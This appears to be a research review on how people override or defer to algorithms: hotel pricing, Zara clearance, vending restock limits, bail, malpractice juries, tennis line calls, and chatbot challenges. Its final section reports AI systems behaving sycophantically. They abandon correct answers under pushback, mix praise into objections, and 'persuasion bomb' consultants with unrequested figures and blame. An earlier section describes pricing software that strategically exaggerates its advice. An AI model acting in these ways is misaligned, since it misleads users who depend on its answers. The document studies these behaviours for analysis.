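The company behind the hotel algorithm advertises the revenue it brings its customers, so it wants their prices to be right. But the managers do all the work of changing prices, so the company would like them to make changes more often than suits them. Garcia and colleagues show that this gives the company a reason to exaggerate its recommendations.

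Suppose the algorithm finds that the best price has risen by 10%. If the manager keeps the old price, the hotel loses $2. If the software recommends a 12% rise and she copies it, the price is 2% too high and the hotel loses 8 cents. An honest recommendation that persuades her 14% of the time leaves an average loss of $1.72. An exaggerated one that persuades her 15% of the time leaves about $1.71, so exaggerating reduces the average loss even when it persuades her only one percentage point more often.

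In the model, managers come to expect the exaggeration and read a recommended 12% as 10%. The company still has to exaggerate, because managers would read an honest 10% as about 8% and give it less attention. Although nobody is fooled, the exaggeration makes prices worse because managers who copy a recommendation copy the exaggerated number.

The estimated factor is 1.2 for the hotels together and ranges from about 1.08 to 1.67 for individual hotels. It is based largely on the prices managers typed in themselves. In those cases, they changed the price by about 0.72% for each 1% that the recommendation had changed. By itself, this implies that managers thought the recommended changes were 1.39 times as large as they should have been. Garcia and colleagues estimate a lower factor because managers are most likely to set their own price when they know something that contradicts the algorithm,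 which lowers the 0.72 further.

However, they had no access to the algorithm, and other habits could produce the same 0.72. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes experiments in which Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) found that people tend to take a fixed weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks. Managers who did this would only partly follow the advice even if it were perfectly honest.

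Advice can also overshoot without being strategic, if an algorithm passes on a noisy estimate without shrinking it towards the average. Garcia and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and they get a similar factor when they drop the assumption that the company chose it. Anyone with access could tell whether the overshoot is strategic by comparing the software's internal forecasts with the prices it displays.

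### What handing over the prices would save

Garcia and colleagues then used the model to estimate what would happen if the algorithm set the prices. Compared with never changing a price, the hotels' current arrangement cuts the losses from mispricing by only 1 to 3%, and by less once the managers' effort counts as a loss. Full delegation would cut them by 4 to 36%, depending on the hotel. About four fifths of the gain comes from changing prices more often, and the rest comes from ending the exaggeration and processing information without effort.

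This is surprising because the managers have more information than the algorithm does. The pooled estimates imply that the algorithm's private information accounts for about 31% of the variation in the best price (the paper's text gives a figure below 20%). The managers' information accounts for the rest, more than two thirds, but they seldom use it. That is why delegating can help even when the algorithm has little information. In this model, the percentage saved by delegating equals the algorithm's share of the information, so a hotel that would save 4% has an algorithm with 4% of the relevant information.

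The range across hotels is more reliable than the figure for any one hotel. When Garcia and colleagues estimated the model without requiring the exaggeration to be the company's best choice, the range hardly changed, but the estimated saving fell from about 17% to 7% at one hotel and rose from 8% to 18% at another.

No hotel in the study handed over its pricing, and not all field experiments elsewhere support doing so. Kesavan and colleagues (2025; also summarised in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*) found that letting people adjust the forecasts behind an inventory algorithm raised profits by 4.92% at an American chain of car-parts shops. A firm can test delegation directly by blocking some overrides and comparing the results. *Human Machine Interaction in Pricing* describes two experiments with over 700,000 products at the online retailer Zalando. The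 first blocked human interventions on products where intervening was forecast to do badly.

### When disagreeing saves work

The hotel method assumes that following the software is the easy option, which is not always true. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied the managers, one for each country, who set clearance prices at the fashion retailer Zara. Every week, software recommended the prices that would maximise revenue. A pilot in 2008 had raised clearance revenue by 5.8%, but during the winter sales of 2010 managers followed only 61% of the recommendations in countries where Zara owned the shops, and 46% in countries with franchises.

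Unlike the hotel managers, who did too little, Zara's managers often did too much. They commonly cut prices that the software recommended leaving alone. Before they had the software, they cut prices to clear stock before the sales ended, and they seem to have kept doing so. The chance of an override rose by about 1 percentage point for each extra week the stock would take to sell out.

Managers had also tried to reduce the number of prices they had to set. Under company rules, once two groups of products reach the same price, they keep matching prices for the rest of the sales. A manager who overrides the software to cut one price to match another therefore has one fewer decision to make every week afterwards, which saves more work than the override takes.

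This may explain why a heavier workload had opposite effects on the two kinds of manager. Each additional price to set raised the chance of an override by 2.6 percentage points where Zara owned the shops and lowered it by 1.5 points in franchises, though the evidence for the second effect is weaker. Some managers apparently coped by merging prices and others by accepting the software's recommendations. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca did not estimate the cost of disagreeing. An estimate from these records would have to include the work that an override saves in later weeks, or it could come out negative.

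Part of the disagreement had little to do with effort. Zara changed the screen to show managers the revenue measure the software was maximising, but this made no clear difference. A year later, Zara added each manager's own figure from the same week of the previous year, and franchise managers' adherence rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to the other managers'. Overriding was as easy as before, but managers could now tell whether their revenue was good or bad.

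Zara introduced the new screen everywhere at once, so the comparison group was the managers of its own shops, who had helped to design it. Adherence rose most, by 15 points, among the franchise managers who had followed the software least, and fell by 5 points among those who had followed it most. Some of this difference is probably chance, because people whose adherence is unusually low or high in one period tend to move back towards the average in the next.

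### Putting a limit on overrides

*A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at a Chinese company that runs more than 59,000 vending machines, where an AI system decides how much of each product to restock. The experiment randomly varied how far 553 workers could override the system. Some could not override it, some could do so freely, and some could only reduce quantities, for at most two products per machine.

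Unlimited overrides reduced inventory by 1.95% but also reduced sales by 1.19%. With the limit, workers reduced inventory by 1.28%, about two thirds as much, without harming sales, because they chose better products to override.

A limit of two overrides forces workers to choose where to use them, even though it adds no clicks or paperwork. A worker who uses one on bottled water can no longer use it on crisps. Without a limit, workers evidently made many changes that were not worth making, so the effort of overriding must have been too small to deter them. If Zhao and colleagues had also tried limits of one, three and four, the results would have shown how quickly the value of an extra override falls.

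### Telling a cost apart from other reasons

The vending experiment also points to a weakness in the hotel study. People who don't override may be saving a limited number of overrides for later. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) models caseworkers who can depart from a scoring system only a limited number of times. They should therefore override only in cases above a threshold, which depends on how much time and how many overrides they have left. In a record of decisions, this threshold looks the same as the effect of a cost of disagreeing.

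Hotel managers can change as many prices as they like, so this does not apply to them. But they may leave a price alone for several other reasons.

| Other reason for leaving the price alone | What to vary or measure | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust of the algorithm | The accuracy figures that managers see, on the same screens | Managers change more prices once they learn that the advice is good |
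| Agreement with the old price | Managers' own view of the best price, for a random sample of unchanged rooms | Their answers are close to the old price |
| Fear of annoying customers | The direction of the recommended change | Managers put off rises more than cuts |
| Habit | The number of steps a change takes | Behaviour stays the same long after the steps become fewer |

The hotel records already contain some of this variation. Managers were most likely to copy the recommendations that had moved furthest, whereas distrust would normally make people more wary of extreme advice.

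The variation in price changes by day of the week is better evidence. One manager made 47% of her price changes on Tuesdays and almost none on Sundays, and most of the other hotels also had a day on which prices hardly changed. The recommendations did not follow the same weekly pattern. The time a manager has available plausibly depends on the day, but there is no obvious reason why she would trust the algorithm on Tuesdays and not on Sundays, or why the old prices would be right only at weekends.

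Fear of customers' reactions does not fit the data well either. A recommended rise of 1% and a recommended cut of 1% each increased the daily chance of a price change by about 16%. Customers can't tell whether the manager copied a price or typed it in, so their reactions can't explain why the thinking cost is ten times the attention cost. Their reactions could still explain part of the attention cost if customers dislike any price change.

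Habit is the hardest explanation to rule out, since a manager who always sets her prices on Tuesdays may be short of time on other days or may just have a routine. Garcia and colleagues found that managers changed about 118 prices on days when they copied the recommendations for at least a whole week of arrivals, and about 73 on other days. This suggests that copying is quicker, but managers may also choose to copy on days when they have more prices to change.

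The evidence would be more convincing if the work itself changed. Huang (2021), in *Pricing Frictions and Platform Remedies*, used differences in the design of Airbnb's pricing screens to show that the effort of setting prices is a plausible reason why hosts' prices respond so poorly to demand. In the nine hotels, the screens stayed the same, so the estimate of the thinking cost depends on the model being right about how managers decide. If the company let managers at half of its hotels type a new price on the first screen, the thinking cost at those hotels should fall by the amount the extra screen adds, and any remaining cost would come from working out the price.

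## Blame, liability and reputation

A hotel manager may know what price she wants but dread explaining an empty hotel to its owner. A quicker pricing screen would not help with that dread, which is part of the accountability cost that keystroke counts and timings don't measure.

To detect the effect of blame, researchers keep the screens and the AI's information the same and change who will see the decision or who will answer for it. If people then override the AI more or less often, the difference is probably not due to effort or a new opinion of the AI. In practice it is hard to change only the blame, and most doubts about the evidence concern what else changed.

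### Bail decisions in Kentucky

In Kentucky, a court employee would phone a judge within 24 hours of an arrest and describe the case. The judge then took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail. From March 2011 to June 2013, the court scored every defendant with the same checklist, which used simple arithmetic rather than machine learning and added points for things like earlier failures to appear in court. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The judge could hear the level but not the total.

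In June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation about high-risk defendants and did not change how risk was scored. The recommendation was a big change from existing practice, because 90% of cases were low or moderate risk and judges had been waiving money bail in only about a third of them.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this law to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it. Judges already had access to the risk levels, so if a recommendation matters only as information about risk, the law should not have changed their decisions. If it also changes who takes the blame, judges should have waived money bail more often.

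Albright told McKay (2025, *Who decides?*) that after the law took effect, some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature. Her argument relies on mistaken releases being visible and mistaken detentions not being visible. McLaughlin and Spiess's penalty makes a mistake worse for someone who went against advice, whereas shared blame makes a mistake less bad for someone who followed it. Suppose a judge minds both kinds of mistake equally and releases anyone whose risk is below 50%. If the legislature takes half the blame for a bad release, the judge will release anyone below 67%, even though the judge's estimates of risk haven't changed.

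Albright's first design, a difference-in-differences analysis, uses about 131,000 cases. It compares the change in how often judges waived money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation. Anything that affected all bail decisions equally in June 2011 cancels out. Judges became about 15 percentage points more likely to waive money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, an increase of about 50% on the earlier rate of 31%. The two groups had moved in parallel before the law, but only for about three months, because the court had changed its scoring formula in March.

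Her second design looks only at defendants close to the line between moderate and high risk. Someone with 13 points is almost as risky as someone with 14, but only the person with 13 got a recommendation. After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to waive money bail just below the line than just above it. Before the law, the gap was 6.5 percentage points, partly because the labels "moderate" and "high" already influenced judges. The gap grew by 6.2 percentage points, which is about 40% of the 16% waiver rate for defendants with 14 points.

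The law also required the phone call to include the risk level, so some judges may have started hearing the level at the same time as the recommendation. Albright estimated how many by looking at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, implying that judges already used the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, the estimated effect of the recommendation itself is an increase of 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30 to 40%.

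This range is less certain than it looks, because the 80% is a ratio of two imprecise estimates. If judges had used the levels in only half of cases, the same formula would put the bottom of the range at about zero. Albright's other check avoids this problem by looking at defendants who faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no risk factors, about 7% of cases. A judge who knows that the charge is minor and the record is clean learns nothing from the label "low risk", but the rate of waiving money bail still rose by about 15 points in this group, from 66%.

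Something other than information about risk therefore seems to have influenced the judges, but it may not have been blame. Judges who went against the recommendation had to give a reason. They only had to say a few words, such as "flight risk", but in the emissions task, having to type a single number was enough to discourage reviewers. Judges may also have felt that they ought to do what the legislature asked. Other provisions of the law, which ran to about 150 pages, may have had an effect too. One directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so Albright removed those offences from her data.

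The effect was between 10 and 20 points at every risk score from 0 to 13. Protection from blame is most valuable when a release is likely to go wrong, while giving a reason is equally bothersome in every case, so an even effect fits the explanation based on bother at least as well as the one based on blame. But the number of decisions that change also depends on how many judges were nearly undecided at each score, which we can't observe, so these figures don't settle which explanation is right.

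Elections change how much blame a judge can expect without changing the algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed. This is good evidence that public scrutiny affects bail decisions, but weaker evidence that judges wanted the algorithm to protect them from blame, because a judge who became tougher on everyone before an election would also follow more advice to detain.

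### How mock jurors treat doctors who disagree

Researchers can also study blame by asking the people who would assign it. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) gave mock jurors a case in which a patient sued a radiologist for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and varied what an AI had found on the same scan. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* and 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025) report how many jurors sided with the patient.

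| What the mock jurors read | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist had no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also found nothing | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also found nothing, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged the abnormality, and jurors learned how often its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

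In the brain bleed case, a radiologist who wrongly dismissed the AI's warning lost the support of about 17 more jurors in every hundred than one who had no AI. In the cancer case, the difference was about 14. Agreeing with an AI that also found nothing brought no comparable benefit, as the differences from having no AI were small enough to be chance. Following an AI therefore doesn't always protect a radiologist compared with not having one. The experiment covered only missed illness, so we don't know how jurors would treat a radiologist who acted on a false alarm.

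The penalty also depends on whether jurors know how often the AI is wrong. When they learned that half of its warnings about brain bleeds were false, they treated the radiologist who had dismissed one about as favorably as the radiologist without AI. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein said that the error rates made jurors "more radiologist friendly". Error rates helped the radiologist much less in the cancer case.

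We can convert the jurors' votes into a dollar cost using some invented numbers. Suppose losing a case costs $1 million and one missed bleed in 50 reaches a jury. If the extra 16.6 points of support for the patient raised the chance of losing by the same amount, having dismissed a warning would add $3,320 to the expected cost of a missed bleed. If one dismissed warning in 20 turns out to be a real bleed, that comes to $166 for each dismissal. Real juries deliberate, so votes don't translate directly into verdicts, and an insurer may pay much of the award. But even a small fraction of $166 could exceed the value of the few seconds it takes to dismiss a warning.

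In a follow-up experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants judged a radiologist who dismissed the AI's correct warning of a brain bleed. In one version the radiologist read the scan once, and in the other they read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports that nearly 75% found a breach of the duty of care after one reading, but only 53% after two. The radiologist was wrong in both versions, so the second reading reduced the blame without improving the diagnosis. It also takes time, so the radiologist reduces blame by spending longer on checking.

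### Following the AI or following standard care

An AI's treatment advice can put a doctor in a harder position when it conflicts with what other doctors do. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave American adults a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as large. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Each participant read one of the four versions and rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was from 1 to 7. The analysis included 1,356 people.

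*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. It included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American juries decide between the two sides' experts.

Comparing doctors who accept and reject the same advice mixes the effect of rejecting it with the effect of the dose, because a doctor who rejects advice to give the standard dose gives an unusual one instead. The table therefore groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

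| Who rated the doctor | Standard dose, as the AI advised | Standard dose, against the AI | Larger dose, as the AI advised | Larger dose, against the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| American adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In 2020, going against the AI's advice lowered the rating by 1.22 points regardless of the dose given, and giving the larger dose lowered it by 0.68 points regardless of the advice. In the American replication, these penalties were 0.42 and 0.29 points. Public attitudes may have changed, but the replication also worded the question differently and asked people to imagine themselves as jurors, so the drop is hard to interpret. Some of the differences in the German groups are small enough to be due to chance.

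A doctor can avoid both penalties by accepting advice to give the standard dose. When the AI recommends the larger dose, the doctor faces one penalty or the other. In the American replication, doctors who accepted the unusual advice scored 5.16 and those who rejected it scored 5.03, which Tacconelli and colleagues found to be statistically equivalent. So following the AI protects doctors most when it recommends what they would normally do.

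All of these ratings are for cases in which the patient was harmed. Tobia and colleagues point out that the total risk also depends on how likely harm is. A doctor who is confident that the AI's dose is dangerous may be safer rejecting it, because a patient who recovers has little reason to sue.

### Tennis umpires and public correction

Tennis officials call a ball in or out before they see any algorithm's output, so they can't defer to it. Since 2006, players at many tournaments have been able to challenge a call. Hawk-Eye, a camera system with an average error of 3.6 millimetres, then shows on a large screen where the ball landed, so any mistake becomes public at once. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) studied how the prospect of public correction changed the original calls. They could compare calls with and without that prospect because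 Hawk-Eye had recorded ball positions at some tournaments before players could challenge. Their data cover 109 men's singles matches in which players couldn't challenge calls and 589 in which they could.

Officials became more likely to call close balls in. They mistakenly called "in" 8.6 percentage points more often, up from about 25%, when the ball landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line, and mistakenly called "out" 4.1 points less often when it landed up to 20 millimetres inside. The mistake rate for all balls within 100 millimetres of the line fell by 1.1 points, which could be chance.

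If officials wrongly let play continue, a successful challenge normally decides the point. A wrong "out" call stops the rally, so after it is corrected the chair umpire still has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players can dispute that decision too. Almog and colleagues think officials were trying to avoid this second dispute.

Players got 33.8% of mistaken "in" calls overturned but only 21.6% of mistaken "out" calls. Officials who only wanted fewer public corrections should have called more balls out. They instead called more balls in, so an overturned "out" call must have been worse for them than an overturned "in" call. If they had previously minded the two mistakes equally, it was at least about 1.6 times as bad.

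Officials may also have learned from Hawk-Eye's corrections. They called "in" only about 43% of balls within 20 millimetres of the line before challenges were introduced and 49% afterwards, so Hawk-Eye may have corrected an old bias towards calling close balls out. But learning alone should have made the closest calls more accurate, and on serves the mistake rate for those calls rose by 7.3 percentage points from about 32%. Officials also reacted more strongly within a match after Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call than after it overturned an "in" call.

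The comparison was not randomized. When Almog and colleagues used only tournaments with data from both periods, the contrast between the two sides of the line fell from 14.5 to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant. Baseball may soon provide better evidence. Major League Baseball introduced a similar system in 2026, and *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (2026) reports 8,447 challenges by late August, of which 53.6% succeeded.

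Measuring accuracy alone would have missed most of the change in tennis officials' behaviour. Almog and colleagues calculate that this change would do more harm than good if a mistaken "in" call were more than about four times as damaging as a mistaken "out" call, even though officials made fewer mistakes in total.

### When agreeing looks worse than disagreeing

People can also lose standing by agreeing with an AI. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) reports an online experiment in which 220 people in the United States identified objects in 50 blurred photographs. After each answer, they saw a suggestion from an AI they knew was right 85% of the time, and they could switch to it. A $5 bonus depended only on whether their final answer for one randomly chosen photograph was right.

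Everyone joined a short video call at the end to hear the result. Almog told half of them that the caller would also go over how often they had switched to the AI's answer, compared with the average participant. Although the caller was a stranger and the review didn't affect their pay, this group switched 4.5 percentage points less often than the other group, which switched in 44% of rounds. The two groups' first answers were equally accurate, but final accuracy was 78.2% in the group expecting the review and 80.9% in the other. In the group expecting the review, 42 of 110 people said the call made them uncomfortable, compared with 27 of 110 in the other group.

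People lost 2.7 right answers for every 4.5 suggestions they refused, so the AI's answers were 60 percentage points more likely to be right than the ones people kept. Almog subtracts this from the AI's 85% accuracy and estimates that the answers people kept were right only about 25% of the time. The true figure may be lower, because the 85% includes easy photographs that people also got right, and the AI was probably less accurate on the ones where people disagreed with it.

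Each refused suggestion cost a person about 6 cents in expected earnings (60% of a one-in-fifty chance at $5). If the people who refused because of the review knew how poor their own answers were, then looking less dependent on the AI was worth at least that much to them, on average, each time they refused.

In the field experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, the audience did have power over people's pay. Almog hired 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market, for the same kind of task. A hiring specialist scored them, and higher scores improved their chance of a second job at double the pay. The freelancers knew that the specialist had instructions to consider only how accurate they would be next time. When the specialist could also see how often they relied on the AI, they switched to its answer in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% when the specialist could not, and their accuracy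 fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Telling them that the specialist knew about their good track records made no difference.

Their worry had some basis. Almog later asked rehired freelancers to score one another and paid them partly according to a partner's accuracy. They deducted slightly more for three switches to the AI than for one wrong answer. At that rate, switching is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of being right by more than about 33 percentage points. If the AI is right 85% of the time, someone should then keep any answer with more than a 52% chance of being right, instead of only those above 85%. But the freelancers' refusals to switch lowered their chance of being right by about 63 points on average, far more than the penalty justified. They must have overestimated their own answers, the penalty, or both.

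### What the audience sees

A juror in the brain bleed case sees a harmed patient and a warning that the radiologist dismissed, so the disagreement looks like the cause of the harm. The caller and the hiring specialist saw how often someone had relied on the AI, but they had no harm to explain. Freelancers feared that agreeing with the AI often would make them look less confident. The share who wanted public feedback to mention confidence in their own judgement more than doubled when they expected that feedback to reveal their use of AI.

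People are likely to be judged more harshly for disagreeing with an AI when others look back at one bad outcome and the AI's advice is on file. This leads them to correct the AI too rarely. But when others judge their ability from a record of how often they relied on the AI, disagreeing is likely to improve their reputation, which leads them to correct it too often.

A radiologist may worry both that she will be sued if she dismisses a warning and that her colleagues think the software does her job. She might then accept every warning that could lead to a lawsuit, and override the AI on minor findings to show her independence. Her overall override rate could look normal even though she was accepting some false warnings and rejecting some correct minor findings.

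None of these experiments varied both pressures at once. A hospital could do this by planting errors in some of the AI's outputs. It would randomly vary whether it investigates bad outcomes only after overrides or equally after acceptances, and whether supervisors can see how often each radiologist agrees with the AI. If blame for overrides is the stronger influence, investigating acceptances as well should lead radiologists to catch more of the planted errors. If they mainly fear looking dependent on the AI, hiding their agreement rates should lead them to change fewer correct outputs.

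## Challenging a chatbot in conversation

A user who doubts a chatbot's answer can type "Are you sure?" in a second or two, usually with no supervisor watching. That takes far less effort than repairing the answer by hand. Most of the effort comes afterwards, when the user has to decide how much to trust the reply. The chatbot may defend its answer at length or withdraw it with an apology, whether the answer was right or wrong.

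### How often people question an answer

For *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used software to mark which of 11 behaviours appeared in each of 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. Users asked for refinements in 85.7% of conversations. They challenged the model much less often, pointing out that it might be missing context in 20.3%, questioning its reasoning in 15.8% and checking a fact in 8.7%.

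These are shares of conversations, so a user who questions one answer out of twenty counts the same as one who questions them all. They also don't measure how many errors went unchallenged, because nobody marked which answers were wrong. Anthropic included only conversations with several exchanges, so the shares leave out users who stopped after one answer and never questioned it in the chat.

About 12% of the conversations produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a finished document or a program. Users refined these more but questioned them less.

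| What the user did | No artifact | Artifact | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for refinements | 84.5% | 94.1% | +9.7 |
| Spotted missing context | 21.0% | 15.8% | −5.2 |
| Checked facts | 9.2% | 5.5% | −3.7 |
| Questioned the reasoning | 16.2% | 13.0% | −3.1 |

Fact-checking drops the most in proportion, by about 40%. Users may assume that a polished product is correct, but the finding is only a correlation. People may ask for artifacts when facts matter less, as in the design of a web page. They may also check the artifacts where Anthropic can't see it, by showing a draft to a colleague or by running a program, which is often quicker than asking the model whether it works.

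Artifact conversations included more refinement, which makes the drop in questioning harder to explain. Users questioned the reasoning in 17.9% of conversations with refinements and 3.2% of those without. If refinement were the only factor, users would have questioned the reasoning in artifact conversations about 1.4 percentage points more often than in other conversations, but they did so 3.1 points less often.

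### Replies that defend the answer

When users challenge an answer, the reply can leave them with more to check than before. *GenAI as a Power Persuader* (Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues, 2025) examined this among consultants at Boston Consulting Group. According to Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, 72 consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The consultants tried to validate the model's answers by asking for justification or pointing out inconsistencies. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the replies.

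*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports that the study included 244 consultants. If the 72 are the consultants who tried to validate an answer, about 70% never tried to.

When a consultant first challenged a recommendation, the chatbot typically replied with more statistics supporting it. Further challenges led to apologies, compliments and assurances of effort, but the recommendation stayed the same. If the consultant persisted, the chatbot used a wider mix of logical argument, claims to credibility and friendly talk of what "we" could achieve. In one reply, it apologised for the confusion and then blamed the consultant, saying "it seems you did not provide any financial data".

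According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, the replies also contained large volumes of data and analysis that nobody had requested, which take time to check. If a challenge takes five seconds to type and the reply contains eight new figures that each take a minute to verify, the user has eight more minutes of checking to do, and another challenge may add eight more. The user could give up at that point without having been persuaded.

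The study is weaker evidence of how often people give in. Walsh describes the tactics but does not say how many consultants changed their minds because of them. A vigorous defence does harm only when the answer is wrong, and Stephen Downes, who writes about online education, doubts that the business case had a correct answer. He also points out that the model was OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023, which may behave differently from current models.

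Newer models can also be hard to read because they mix objections with agreement. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) gave seven models requests that contained a false statement, such as a student asking for study resources on something untrue. The models objected in 65.3% of their replies, but nearly half of the replies that objected also praised or confirmed the statement, usually before objecting to it. In an experiment with 300 people, readers could mistake objections for neutral replies or even agreement. A user who disputes a correct answer may likewise think the chatbot has conceded.

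### What a concession tells the user

Even a clear concession may give no information about whether an answer was wrong. Suppose 20 of a chatbot's 100 answers are wrong, a user disputes all 100 with "Are you sure?", and the chatbot concedes 60% of the time, whether it was right or wrong.

| | Answer was wrong | Answer was right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the challenge | 20 | 80 | 20% |
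| Chatbot gives way | 12 | 48 | 20% |
| Chatbot stands by its answer | 8 | 32 | 20% |

The chance that the chatbot's answer was wrong is still 20% whether it concedes or stands by the answer. Its reply therefore gives the user no reason to act differently, and the challenge is useless as a test, however little effort it takes. Users who trust the concessions do worse than if they had never challenged the chatbot. Even if it replaces all 12 of the wrong answers it concedes with right ones, they finish with 44 right answers instead of 80.

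A chatbot that never gives way is just as uninformative. A challenge works as a test only if the chatbot gives way more often when it is wrong than when it is right. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both rates in small models that anyone can download. Each model answered multiple-choice questions, received the message "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", wrote a reply and answered again. Lee also varied the reply's maximum length in tokens (words or pieces of words).

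The table converts Lee's percentages for one model, Qwen3-4B, into numbers of answers to 1,000 exam questions.

| | Reply of up to 96 tokens | Reply of up to 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers before the challenge | 658 | 660 |
| Right answers abandoned | 55 (8.4%) | 90 (13.6%) |
| Wrong answers repaired | 42 (12.3%) | 147 (43.2%) |
| Change in the number of right answers | −13 | +57 |

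About 34% of the answers were wrong at first. With short replies, 43% of the switches between right and wrong (42 of 97) started from a wrong answer, so a switch was only slight evidence of an error. With long replies, the share was 62%. These figures leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, and including them would make a change of answer somewhat better evidence of an error. The longer reply let the model work through the question again, which makes the challenge more like a second attempt than a test of confidence.

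Lee derives a rule for when the second answers are better overall. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, k the share of right answers the model abandons, and c the share of wrong answers it repairs. The change in accuracy is

(1 − a) × c − a × k

which is positive only if a is below c/(c + k). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, that limit is 76%.

By this rule, a tendency to give way that helps a weak model can make a strong one much less accurate. If a model with the same two rates started out 95% right, challenging each of 1,000 answers would correct 22 wrong answers and spoil 129 right ones, or about one useful switch in seven. To break even, the model would have to abandon fewer than 2.3% of its right answers, though a better model probably would abandon fewer.

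### When recent models give way

Researchers call it *sycophancy* when a model agrees with a user instead of telling the truth. In 2023, Laban and colleagues found that asking "Are you sure?" made the models of the time change their answers and lowered their accuracy. Recent models do much better on plain facts.

In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. A scripted user asked a question and then pushed the same answer or opinion three times. When the question had a known answer, the user always pushed a wrong one.

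| What the user pushed | Share of conversations in which the model ended up agreeing |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer about an easily checked fact | 1.3% |
| A wrong answer to a puzzle, refuted by one clue | 6.4% |
| A wrong answer to a puzzle, refuted only by combining four or more clues | 29.7% |
| An exact value for something unknowable | 8.0% |
| One side of a contested policy | 13.1% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

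The rate on puzzles reached 48% when refuting the user's answer took 12 or 16 clues. Models wrongly accept claims that take a lot of work to check for much the same reason that human reviewers do.

Most of these concessions came on puzzles the model could not reliably solve. Among the harder puzzles, models conceded in 3.5% of conversations about those they could usually solve and 35.5% of conversations about those they usually couldn't. This breakdown makes the models look better than a single concession rate would, but it offers users limited reassurance, because people most need a second opinion on claims that are hard to check, and there a model may adopt whatever wrong answer they suggest.

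Yang and colleagues tested two models with maximum reasoning, and neither agreed with wrong answers about the harder puzzles. With less reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 had agreed in 19.2% of conversations about these puzzles, and GPT-5.6 Luna in 12.5%. Maximum reasoning also let the models solve nearly all the puzzles before users pressured them. It helped less on questions with no correct answer, where GPT-5.6 Luna still endorsed about 90% of the personal choices that users pushed.

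Pressing the models harder had little added effect. Appeals to authority or emotion were slightly less effective than plain repetition, and 84% of the final concessions had already appeared after the first challenge, so a user who learned nothing from that challenge is unlikely to learn much from a third.

The scripted user was never right about a factual question, so these results can't distinguish a model with good judgement from a stubborn one. *Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, September 2026) tested ten models for both, using questions about pictures of geometric and physical scenes. When a model had answered correctly, the user asserted a wrong answer, and when it had answered wrongly, the user asserted the right one. In another version, the user only suggested that the answer might be different. The researchers subtracted the changes that occurred when the user merely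 asked for a final answer.

After that subtraction, challenges made the models abandon 6 to 73 percentage points of their right answers. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up the fewest, but it also accepted the fewest corrections, at 15 points. Grok 4.6 gave up almost as few right answers and accepted far more corrections, so its concessions are more useful to a user. These rates may overstate the problem for people who use higher reasoning settings, because Jawaid and colleagues set reasoning to low or off wherever they could.

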